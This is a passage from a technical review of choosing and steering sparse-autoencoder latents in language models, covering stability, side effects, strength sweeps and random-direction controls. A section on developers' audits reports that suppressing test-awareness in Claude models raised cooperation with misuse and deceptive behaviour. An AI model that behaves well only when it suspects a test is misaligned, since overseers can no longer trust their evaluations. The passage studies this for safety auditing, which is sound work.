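Testing every candidate in many texts is expensive, so Duan tried to predict the results from properties that don't require any steering. The study measures two aspects of an edit. *Effect stability* is the average similarity between the change in logits in each text, $\Delta\ell_i$, and the mean change over all texts, $\overline{\Delta\ell}$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell})\bigr|$$

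*Collateral spread* is the average number of frequently active latents at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of $\Delta\ell_i$. An edit that changes 12 later latents and moves the logits by 3.5 units has a spread of about 3.4. Without the division, latents that do almost nothing would have the lowest spread.

Duan measured both for 300 latents in each of four models, adding one unit of the decoder direction at the last token of a text. The predictors included how close the latent's direction is to others in the SAE, how often the latent fires and with which other latents, and how strongly its direction affects the logits when applied directly. A regression on some of the latents then ranked the others, and Duan steered with 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking on new texts:

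| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Spread, predicted clean | Spread, predicted messy | Significant improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 | Spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 | Spread |

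Among the larger models, Llama showed the clearest gain, with spread 26% lower in the latents predicted to be clean. In Gemma it was only 4% lower. The result for spread in GPT-2 is less certain, because it was not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests and weakened when Duan doubled the strength of the edit. The table compares the latents predicted to be best with those predicted to be worst. Compared with random latents, the gain in GPT-2's stability was 0.032, less than half the difference shown.

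Stability was low in Gemma and Llama even for the latents predicted to be clean. If a latent's effects are all about the same size, a stability of 0.22 means that its effects in two different texts have an average similarity of at most about 0.05. Hoang and colleagues also found that consistent effects are rare.

No single property predicted clean edits in every model. In GPT-2, the best predictor of how many later latents changed was a latent's closeness to other decoder directions; in Pythia and Llama, it was the latent's direct effect on logits. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many latents, screening improved stability instead of spread. Anyone using this method therefore has to measure a sample of latents from their own SAE and fit the regression to those. The spread measure also counts every change in later latents, including changes the edit needs to work.

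### Whether easily steered latents spread more

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a latent must be steered to change a model's behaviour. They chose latents that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, steered with each at strengths from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared that strength with how crowded the latent was, measured as its average similarity to the 50 nearest decoder directions.

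Crowded latents needed smaller coefficients to reach the threshold, except in Qwen3 8B. The strongest correlation between crowding and coefficient size was −0.546, among 73 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation ranged from −0.29 to −0.51 at two layers and disappeared at a third, closer to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was about −0.2. In Qwen3 8B, crowded latents were less likely to reach the threshold, and among those that did, crowding made no difference to the coefficient needed.

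The spread arithmetic may explain this. Adding a crowded latent's direction also pushes the activation along its neighbours' directions, and if these promote refusal too, the effects add up. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with a refusal direction as the neighbours of other latents. This is suggestive but not an independent check, because the researchers built the refusal direction by averaging the decoder directions of the latents they were studying. They also judged every latent by its effect on refusal, whatever its label, so a latent for illegal drugs could count as easy to steer because its neighbours cause refusals.

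If neighbouring latents produce much of the steering effect, latents that are easy to steer might also have more side effects. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and they call this the most important open question for using their results in practice. Judging by the arithmetic, steering a crowded latent probably affects other latents more than steering an uncrowded one at the same strength. Duan found a correlation of 0.47 in GPT-2 between crowding and the number of later latents that changed, which is consistent with this.

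It is fairer, though, to compare edits at the strength each latent needs, because a crowded latent needs less. Suppose a crowded latent needs 3 units and has neighbours at a similarity of 0.4, while an isolated one needs 10 units and has neighbours at 0.1. The edits move these neighbours by similar amounts, 1.2 and 1.0 units. The isolated latent's edit is also more than three times as long, so it moves distant directions further and weakens the rest of the activation more.

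Duan's spread measure comes closest to a fair test because it divides by the size of the effect. When the ranking used only the geometry of the SAE's weights, which includes crowding, the latents predicted to be clean had 13% less spread in GPT-2 and 17% less in Llama. Neither difference remained significant after the strictest correction, and the differences in Pythia and Gemma were not significant. The effect size also includes any change in the logits, wanted or not. None of these studies compared crowded and isolated latents at strengths that produce the same wanted change, so a small coefficient is not evidence of a clean edit.

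### Single latents, groups and supervised directions

*AxBench* compares latents with methods that learn from examples of the concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1 trains a single direction, LoReFT trains a more flexible edit to the activations, and LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights. The table gives steering scores out of 2 for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with Arad and colleagues' own runs in the last two rows.

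| Method | Learns from examples | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | No | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Yes | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | Yes | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Single latent, *AxBench* | No | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Single latent, rerun | No | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Single latent, output score at least 0.1 | No | 0.546 | 0.470 |

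Arad and colleagues say filtering improved scores two- to threefold, which is true relative to the original *AxBench* scores. Relative to their own unfiltered rerun, scores rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Even without filtering, the rerun raised the layer 31 score from 0.140 to 0.387, possibly because of different instructions or an inconsistent judge. That increase is larger than the effect of the filter, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little.

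Filtering also changes which concepts are averaged. The other methods had to steer towards every concept in the benchmark, whereas the filtered score covers only those whose latents passed. The filtered score shows that some latents steer about as well as a trained direction, but the filter may have removed the latent for the particular concept a user needs.

Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select and label the latents, and report that SAEs then come close to LoRA on *AxBench*. Using labelled data makes the comparison with supervised methods fairer, but gives up the advantage of not needing examples. Prompting did better than every other method in the table. A prompt is therefore the better first choice for someone who only wants the model to write about a subject. Latents are an option when a prompt isn't enough, for example to test whether the model relies on a concept internally.

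Editing a group of latents may help when the SAE has split a concept across several latents. A common way to build a group is to rank latents by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour and take the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this is not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Latents whose directions were close to that of a probe for the behaviour steered about as well as the top-ranked ones, which suggests adding them to the group.

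A group of latents helps most when its members contribute different parts of the concept. Suppose three latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a supervised direction that is known to work. If the latents are at right angles to one another, their sum has a similarity of 0.87 to that direction. If they are near-copies, the sum stays at about 0.5, and adding more of them amounts to steering harder with one. Each added latent also has its own neighbours, so steering with a group can affect more other latents than steering with any single member.

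A supervised direction can be useful even to someone who wants to edit through latents, because comparing it with the SAE's decoder directions gives a list of candidate latents that doesn't depend on their labels or activations. But a test should first show that editing along the direction changes the model's behaviour, since a probe may work well as a detector and still point along a direction the model doesn't use.

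### A procedure for selecting latents

This procedure narrows a large SAE down to a few candidates for a full test.

1. Write down the change you want and how you will recognise it in the output. Collect prompts from the intended use and set some aside for the end. Score a plain prompt on the rest, and a supervised direction too if you have labelled examples, so that you know what a latent has to beat.

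2. Gather candidates in more than one way. Include latents whose labels match, latents that are active on texts with the concept, and latents whose decoder directions promote the right words. If you have a direction that already works, add the latents closest to it. Searching only by activation would have missed the "hair" latent.

3. Steer with each candidate on several neutral prompts and discard those that hardly change the output. Use the output score or Δ Token Confidence to rank them, then read some of the text. Look for latents that promote words that merely follow the concept, as "lenses" follows "contact", and for latents that only make the text incoherent. If you plan to ablate, test by ablating on texts where the latent is active.

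4. Measure stability on at least a few dozen texts from the intended use. Average the similarity over pairs of texts, as FEGA does. Comparing each effect with the mean gives inflated values for small samples: with 16 texts, completely unrelated effects would still score about 0.25. Keep the signs, because Duan's main measure treats a latent with opposite effects in different texts as stable.

5. Compare the spread of the remaining candidates at strengths that produce the same amount of the wanted change, which requires trying several strengths for each. Count the later latents that change, and check which concepts they stand for. A latent that needs a low strength gets no credit for that alone.

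6. If there are too many candidates for steps 4 and 5, measure a few hundred latents from the same SAE and fit a regression like Duan's to rank the rest. Check the ranking on latents that you left out of the fit before relying on it.

7. If no single latent passes, try a small group whose members have clearly different directions, or use the supervised direction itself. Run the two or three best options on the prompts you set aside, since the winner among many candidates will usually look better in the tests that selected it than it really is.

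## Making an edit and checking its effects

An edit's strength can matter as much as the choice of latent. A weak edit may change nothing, and a strong one may turn the text into nonsense. At intermediate strengths, the model may do something the latent's label doesn't predict. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with individual latents and read the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran thousands of edits on three small chat models and compared them with several controls.

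### Setting the strength

The same steering coefficient can make a large edit in one model and a small one in another, because activation vectors differ greatly in length between models. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen edited, the average length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. With a decoder direction of length 1, a coefficient of 10 adds a vector 29% as long as the average activation in Llama but less than 1% as long in Qwen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore tested coefficients of up to ±1,000 in Qwen, ±400 in Gemma and ±10 in Llama.

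Suppose an activation has length $L$ and the edit adds $c$ units at right angles to it. The edit then changes the activation's length and direction by

$$\frac{\lVert x_{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + (c/L)^2}, \qquad \cos(x_{\text{new}}, x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c/L)^2}}$$

With $c = 1{,}000$ and $L = 1{,}577$, the activation should become 18% longer. In Qwen it became 57% longer, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute to variation between tokens. Activations on the tokens that Qwen generated had an average length of only about 840 units, for which the formula gives 55%. An average over the prompt can therefore badly understate an edit's effect on length, so it is safer to measure the actual change in length and direction on the tokens that the edit affects.

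### Sweeping the strength

A sweep applies the same edit at a range of strengths. In 2024, Anthropic did this with 29 latents, including one for neutrality and impartiality that lowered the model's score on a test of social bias. Coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected scores on a broad knowledge test, and Anthropic called this range a "sweet spot". Ronge and colleagues object that the scores may have held up because the latents were doing very little, so a sweep has to measure the intended change as well as the damage.

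Their own experiments used public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents in each. They reproduced the basic results that Templeton and colleagues had reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. A coffee latent in layer 18 fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and it fired more strongly the more closely a sentence was related to coffee. When this latent was steered with a coefficient of 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, it completed a sentence about a Brazilian crop with a health product instead of Arabica coffee. Steering with latents for sadness, hypothetical statements and lists also had the effects expected from their labels.

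Other latents had less predictable effects:

| Latent's label | Start of the text | No steering | With steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at 5, hot tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

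The coffee and health latent also began to affect the model's grammar at a strength of 8. Each result is a single continuation of 70 tokens, produced with one random seed. The change from baseball to soccer could mean that a weak push towards tennis favours sports in general, or it could be a chance result of slightly different word probabilities. Sampling many texts at each strength would distinguish the two explanations.

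Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect. The size of the edits may explain part of this pattern. Activation vectors usually grow longer with depth, so the same coefficient makes a larger relative change in an early layer, and the researchers did not adjust for this.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took many samples at each strength. One of their Qwen latents had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked Qwen eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each question at each of five strengths.

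| Coefficient | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding more of the latent's direction removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the direction produced them. At a steering strength of 500, Qwen instead took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, describing itself in one answer as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength passed a test for repetition and varied wording, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

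A similar latent in Gemma gave a cleaner result. At −200, the model spoke as "we" in 100% of answers, up from 6%, and the text was about as varied as before. However, 61% of answers still contained a disclaimer, down from 97%, so most answers combined the new voice with the disclaimer.

The original label may partly explain why the Qwen result was surprising. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the latent's most activating texts to two fresh instances of Claude Opus 4.7. Both described introspective reflection, which is close to the contemplative voice, and neither mentioned disclaimers. With a better label from the same texts, researchers might have predicted much of what the sweep found.

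Two other Qwen latents show why a curve alone isn't enough to judge an edit. With one, the share of texts containing philosophical words rose from 0% at a steering strength of −1,000 to 50% without steering and 99% at 500. With the other, the share fell from 51% at 500 to 1% at 1,000, but 89% of the texts at 1,000 had broken down, mostly into loops of repeated words. On the curve alone, that drop could look like a switch to another voice.

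### Testing unrelated tasks

An edit can change text unrelated to the latent's label. Ronge and colleagues found a latent in layer 29 that was labelled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". They prompted the model with the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin, and with a steering coefficient of −20, it used words such as "casket". The latent seems to represent the word fragment "coff". Another latent, labelled as representing Morocco, affected other words containing "mor". A third, labelled as representing exposure to hazards, suppressed the word "exposure" in a passage about photography.

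Prompts about coffee, Morocco or hazards would not have revealed these effects. Tests should therefore include other meanings of the same words, words with similar spelling, and ordinary tasks unrelated to the label.

Context matters especially for ablation, because ablating a latent has an effect only where the latent fires. A latent labelled as references to drinks didn't fire on "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison", so ablating it would affect only the second text.

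Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three Qwen latents, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder and the cosmos. To test the effect of edits on unrelated tasks, they asked for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a tyre. Subtracting 500 units of any one latent's direction left the tasks intact, but subtracting 500 units of all three together damaged every task. Some recipes kept their layout but had invented codes in place of ingredients or quantities, and the engine explanation kept repeating "high-pressure". Subtracting any two directions also broke the engine explanation, though most pairs left the recipe and tyre instructions readable.

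The researchers conclude that the model needs at least one of the three latents to fill a text with sensible content. Their edit doesn't test this, because it goes far beyond removing the latents. The philosophy latent's average activation was about 12 units higher on introspective answers than on the practical tasks. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, ablating it would subtract something of that order, not 500 units. The researchers also chose these latents because they were more active on introspective answers, so they were probably only weakly active on a recipe, leaving little to remove. The experiment does show that a large push away from several latents can damage tasks that survive the same push away from one.

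### Comparing with random directions

A large enough push in almost any direction will damage a model's text. To find out whether the damage comes from the particular latent, an experimenter can add a random vector of the same size at the same layer and run the same tests. For several latents at once, the size to match is the length of their combined vector. The three directions in Qwen overlap slightly, so subtracting 500 units of each moves the activation by about 955 units. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared this with moving it 1,000 units along the philosophy latent's direction and along 50 random ones:

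| Edit in Qwen | Text with invented codes | Loops or very short text | Word variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three latents, −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| One latent, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |

Word variety is measured relative to unsteered text, which scores 1. All three edits made the activation 50% to 58% longer and turned it by about the same angle. The difference in invented codes is probably even larger than the counts indicate. The researchers read the six flagged texts from random directions and judged only one borderline. The others contained loops or ordinary parentheses such as "fiscal year (FY)". None of the seven texts from the joint edit was flagged by mistake because of an ordinary parenthesis.

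Random directions, however, produced loops about twice as often as the latents did, so the joint edit in Qwen caused a different kind of damage rather than more damage of every kind. Tests on five other groups of three latents, chosen because they were active on the practical tasks and matched for size, support this reading. None of the 360 texts contained the invented codes, but 8% to 54% were loops or very short, depending on the group.

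Comparing edits to three latents with edits to one also requires matching their total size. In Llama, subtracting 10 units of each of three directions broke 5 of 24 answers to the practical tasks, while subtracting 10 units of one direction broke none of 30. A single-direction edit of the same total size as the three combined broke 3 of 24 and reduced word variety just as much as they did. Most of the apparent effect of combining latents therefore came from making a larger edit. With positive edits of equal size, however, three latents reduced word variety more than one did, to 0.42 compared with 0.79, though neither edit produced loops.

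In Gemma, adding 200 units of each of three latents' directions broke 58% of answers to the practical tasks, while random directions of the same total size broke 2%. This is good evidence that the latents' directions mattered. The evidence that combining them mattered is weaker. Adding 200 units of a single latent's direction broke no answers, but that edit was much smaller than the joint edit, which had a total size of 345 units. At 400 units, the single latent broke 39%.

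The number of random directions also affects how much the control can rule out. With five directions, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no invented codes in 240 texts, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6%. With 50 directions, the upper limit fell to 0.54%. Other latents from the same SAE are a useful second control, since a random direction may lie almost at right angles to everything the model uses.

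### Checking that the text stays coherent

Automatic checks for broken text often look for simple repetition. The check in this study flagged texts that were shorter than 20 characters, repeated a word at least six times in a row, or repeated a character at least 21 times. It missed text that kept repeating the same phrases. When the researchers added 500 units of each of the three Qwen directions, the check flagged none of the answers to the practical tasks as broken, although word variety had fallen to about a third of normal.

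The measure of variety was the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. A 200-word text with 120 different words has a ratio of 0.6. Recipes repeat words more than essays do, and long texts more than short ones, so the steered and unsteered texts should answer the same prompts and be about the same length. The check for loops is still necessary, because one of the five other groups of latents had a relative variety of 1.17, above normal, even though 54% of its texts were loops or very short.

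A more elaborate measure uses the unsteered model to calculate how predictable the steered text is:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_0(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, and $p_0$ is the probability that the unsteered model gives it after the prompt and the earlier tokens. A high value does not necessarily indicate nonsense, because a genuine change of voice is harder to predict than repetition. In Qwen, the contemplative text scored 6.8 times the normal value, while a list of disconnected words separated by commas scored only 1.3 times. A filter that requires low values would therefore keep the list and reject the contemplative text.

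This problem affected Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's search for more latents that switch from one voice to another. Before starting, they defined a switch as a drop of at least 30 percentage points in the use of a latent's typical words, with few loops and an NLL below twice the normal value. They then generated 12,000 texts to test the 50 Qwen latents most closely linked to introspective answers. They classified 38 latents as changing steadily or hardly at all, and 11 as breaking down. The only candidate left was the latent that produced the list with commas, so the search found no new switches.

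This null result doesn't show that switches are rare, because the rule would also have missed the disclaimer latent, whose typical words became more common at 500 and whose NLL was too high. The researchers then searched for the largest changes in vocabulary. Reviewers told to reject doubtful cases rejected the ten strongest as broken text. The disclaimer latent ranked second in that search, so its text was presumably among those ten, which makes the switch in Qwen seem less certain.

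The researchers say that the strengths needed to change Qwen's voice also make it repeat itself. They did not run the search on Gemma or Llama, whose output stayed more varied at useful strengths, so nobody knows how common such switches are. They also had no human ratings of coherence.

An edit can have side effects even when the text stays fluent. Adding 10 units of one Llama latent put its characteristic vocabulary, such as "consciousness" and "intelligence", into 50% to 80% of the answers on each practical task. These words were out of place in answers such as a soup recipe. Word variety stayed slightly above normal, and 83% of the answers passed the repetition test, so a coherence check alone would have missed the problem.

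### What ablation leaves behind

Ablating a general latent can leave its concept in place on texts where a more specific latent has absorbed that concept. In the earlier example, the latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short", so ablating it there removes nothing. Ablating the latent for "short" removes both the spelling information and the word's own representation.

Someone who ablates a general latent for dogs should test the edit on specific cases, such as poodles and beagles, as well as on the word "dog". If the model still represents the concept in some of these cases, the latents active there are candidates for a second ablation. Ablating any one of them, however, is likely to remove something more specific than the intended concept.

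Another option is to remove everything that lies along the general latent's direction, whichever latent wrote it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - (d \cdot x)\,d$$

Here $d$ is the direction scaled to length 1. In the spelling example, $d$ is the direction for "starts with S", so the edit removes the spelling information from "short" and keeps the word's own representation. It also removes any part of the concept that the SAE left in its error term. But unrelated latents lose whatever they contribute along $d$.

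Even if an edit completely removes a concept at one layer, later layers can rebuild it from other tokens, where the edit may have had nothing to remove. The model may also express the same idea in other words, as with "casket", so a test of the output should look for the idea itself as well as the words on the latent's label.

### Combining several edits

Several small edits can add up to a large one. Adding $s$ units along each of $k$ perpendicular directions produces a combined edit of length $s\sqrt{k}$. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the combined edit typically moves the activation by about $s\sqrt{k/n}$ along an unrelated random direction.

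Suppose $n$ is 4,096, $s$ is 10, and the SAE has 32,768 latents with random directions. All of them start with a score of zero and need a score of 1 to fire. One edit typically changes an unrelated score by 0.16, so almost certainly no unrelated latent fires. With four edits, the typical change is 0.31 and about 20 latents fire. With ten, it is 0.49 and about 700 fire. The number of latents that fire grows much faster than the typical change in score.

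In this example, one edit of 32 units would cause as much interference as ten edits of 10 units, because only the combined length matters. Keeping that length fixed with $k$ edits means dividing each coefficient by about $\sqrt{k}$ when the directions are at right angles, and by more when they point in similar directions. Adding one edit at a time and repeating the tests after each also makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

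In *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, Zhou (2026) gives a reason this interference doesn't cancel out. A combined edit raises some unrelated latents' scores and lowers others, but ReLU sets every negative score to zero, so only the increases remain. If the scores are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\zeta$, the average activation after ReLU is $\zeta/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,\zeta$.

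The mathematics doesn't support Zhou's stronger claim that combinations collapse beyond a critical number of latents, which can be calculated. One proof treats the square root as a curve that bends upwards, when it bends downwards, so its conclusion about how random variation in overlap affects average interference is the opposite of the correct one. The formula for the critical number also has no solution for an SAE with eight latents per dimension, which is what Zhou's experiment used.

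That experiment used Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images and text, and about 500 latents for properties such as "red" or "cylinder". Zhou added up random selections of their directions, passed the sum through the SAE and measured how much activation appeared in latents outside the selection. Zhou counted a combination as collapsed once this unwanted activation exceeded 10% of the length of the sum. The latents for real properties collapsed with fewer directions than Zhou predicted for random ones, as expected if related properties overlap. But Zhou measured collapse in the SAE's activations, not the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many edits a model can take before its text gets worse.

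Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that some interference between unrelated concepts also recurs across models, so a side effect found in one model is worth checking for in others.

### Edits in developers' audits

Anthropic uses SAEs to examine its own models before release. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on testing that model, includes a section on "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internal workings. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

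To find the latents that affected a particular output, Anthropic used gradient attribution, which estimates the result of an ablation without running it. In its usual form, the estimated change in an output $y$ from ablating latent $j$ is

$$\Delta y \approx -z_j\, d_j^{\top} \nabla_x y$$

where $\nabla_x y$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Templeton and colleagues had found that such estimates agreed with real ablations much better than the latents' activations did. The method can still miss effects that appear only when the change is large, so it works best for narrowing down the candidates before ablating them.

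Anthropic has also edited internal representations to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how auditors inhibited the model's representations of this evaluation awareness in long simulated conversations and in "honeypot" scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the same kind of edit modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* quotes a passage reporting that a similar edit increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in other recent models. "Representations" can mean SAE latents or directions found with labelled examples, so these results are evidence about editing activations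 in general, not about latents in particular.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The model may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test, in which case ordinary tests make it look safer than it is. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, writes that the second explanation shouldn't be difficult to test. One way would be to apply the edit while giving the model realistic harmful requests that it shows no sign of suspecting are tests. If it complied more often there too, the edit would be affecting more than its response to being tested.

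An edit could also weaken a model's refusals by damaging the model generally. In a paper on how steering can compromise safety, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen note earlier evidence that random directions are not a neutral control. An audit should therefore compare the edit with both random directions of the same size and unrelated latents, and check the model's ordinary abilities. It also needs to confirm that the edit removed the model's awareness of being tested. According to Mowshowitz, steering made Opus 4.6 mention less often that it was being tested, but had less effect on its unstated awareness.

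The question has become more pressing with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of that model's automated audits, and a judge scored whether recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice. It appeared to have done so in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card contains almost nothing about whether recognising tests made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out would be to repeat the same scenarios with the awareness suppressed, alongside the controls above.

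## Training autoencoders to give more stable latents

Ordinary SAE training doesn't reward latents for firing steadily, having one meaning or recurring across seeds, so researchers have tried adding these requirements to training. Most of their methods target a single problem, and reducing one problem can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Much of the evidence is about reconstruction, labels and matching between runs, so it is of little use for judging whether edits work better.

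### Firing steadily across tokens

A latent labelled "plant biology" should stay active throughout a sentence about photosynthesis, while a latent for plural nouns should activate only on those nouns. Ordinary SAEs treat every token as a separate example, so their training doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of latent. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) divide the latents into a high-level group (the first 20%), meant for topic and meaning, and a low-level group (the other 80%), meant for grammar and particular words.

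For a token with activation $x_t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\,\text{high}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{high}}$ is a reconstruction from the high-level latents alone, so the left-hand term trains them to reconstruct as much of the activation as possible. The middle term uses all the latents, so the low-level ones can reconstruct the rest. The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$ has weight $\alpha = 1$ and applies only to the high-level latents.

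To compute the contrastive term, the researchers load a batch of $N$ pairs, each made of a token and the token just before it. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level activations on the later token of pair $i$ and those on the earlier token of pair $j$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln \frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{ij}}}$$

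In the left-hand sum, the numerator grows when a token and its predecessor activate the same high-level latents. The denominator also grows when the token's latents resemble those of the earlier tokens in other pairs, which mostly come from unrelated text. The loss is therefore low when a token shares more high-level latents with its predecessor than with tokens from unrelated text. The right-hand sum is the same comparison starting from the earlier token.

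Suppose a batch has one pair from a biology textbook and one from a contract. If the similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 across pairs, every fraction is 0.69 and the loss is 0.74. If the same latents are active on everything, all four similarities are equal, every fraction is 0.5 and the loss rises to 1.39. A latent that is always active therefore does not lower the loss. Replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on the change between neighbouring tokens made the high-level latents less steady and less informative about the topic.

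They trained Temporal SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. To measure steadiness, they took each latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own activation, and averaged over the latents active in a text. Lower values mean steadier latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| SAE | Jump, all latents | Jump, high-level 20% | Jump, low-level 80% | Variance explained |
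| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.13 | – | – | 0.76 |

The high-level latents became steadier and the low-level ones less steady, so the average over all latents barely changed. Auto-interpretability scores matched those of the other SAEs on Gemma and were slightly lower on Pythia.

The researchers also trained probes on the latents to predict the subject, source question and part of speech of tokens from exam questions. Temporal SAEs did clearly better on subject and source question, with little or no loss on part of speech. Their latents also helped reveal an unwanted pattern in a dataset of human judgements about chatbot answers. Latents for formal language and quotations were more active on rejected answers, apparently because those answers were longer (49 tokens on average, against 38).

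To test steering, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues chose 30 concepts and raised the matching latent in each SAE to nine strengths between 10 and 15,000. A language model graded whether the resulting text contained the concept and whether it was coherent. Temporal SAEs gave a better tradeoff between the two than the researchers' own Matryoshka SAE and a public one. For example, strong steering with a Temporal latent for medical case reports still produced a case report, whereas the corresponding Matryoshka latent produced a string of repeated digits.

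This is direct evidence on edits, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the grader judged each text against the label of the latent that produced it, and the public SAE's labels were often narrower and therefore harder to satisfy. For example, one Temporal latent was labeled "book titles and authors", while the label of its public counterpart was about books in a series. Second, the researchers credit the high-level latents for the result, but seven of the Temporal latents they list have index numbers outside the first 20%, which makes them low-level if the numbering follows the paper's convention.

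None of these tests includes paraphrased text. Huang and colleagues' repair compared a text with its paraphrase during training, but the temporal loss compares neighbouring tokens, so a latent could stay active throughout a sentence and never fire on its paraphrase.

### When a concept changes from token to token

Some concepts last for only a word, such as a name, a negation or a single sarcastic adjective. The temporal loss mildly discourages high-level latents from representing these. If ten high-level latents are equally active and one is replaced by another, the cosine similarity between the two tokens' high-level activations is still 0.9. A high-level latent can therefore represent a short-lived concept, but a low-level latent can do so without this penalty.

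Comparing more distant tokens increases the loss of detail. In one variant on Pythia-160M, the researchers paired each token with a random one from the previous 25. The accuracy of probes using five latents rose by 0.11 for identifying the source question and fell by 0.10 for identifying part of speech.

A latent can also keep firing after the text has moved on from its concept. The researchers joined four unrelated passages, including a letter by Charles Darwin and a question about algebra. The strongest high-level activations mostly changed at the joins, but some latents kept firing in later passages unrelated to their labels. The researchers suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context. The training could also be responsible, because the loss treats a pair that straddles a change of topic like any other pair. This does little harm if the goal is to detect whether a document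 mentions a concept. It matters more for finding the sentence that mentions it, or for ablating the latent only where the concept is present.

### Keeping general latents active

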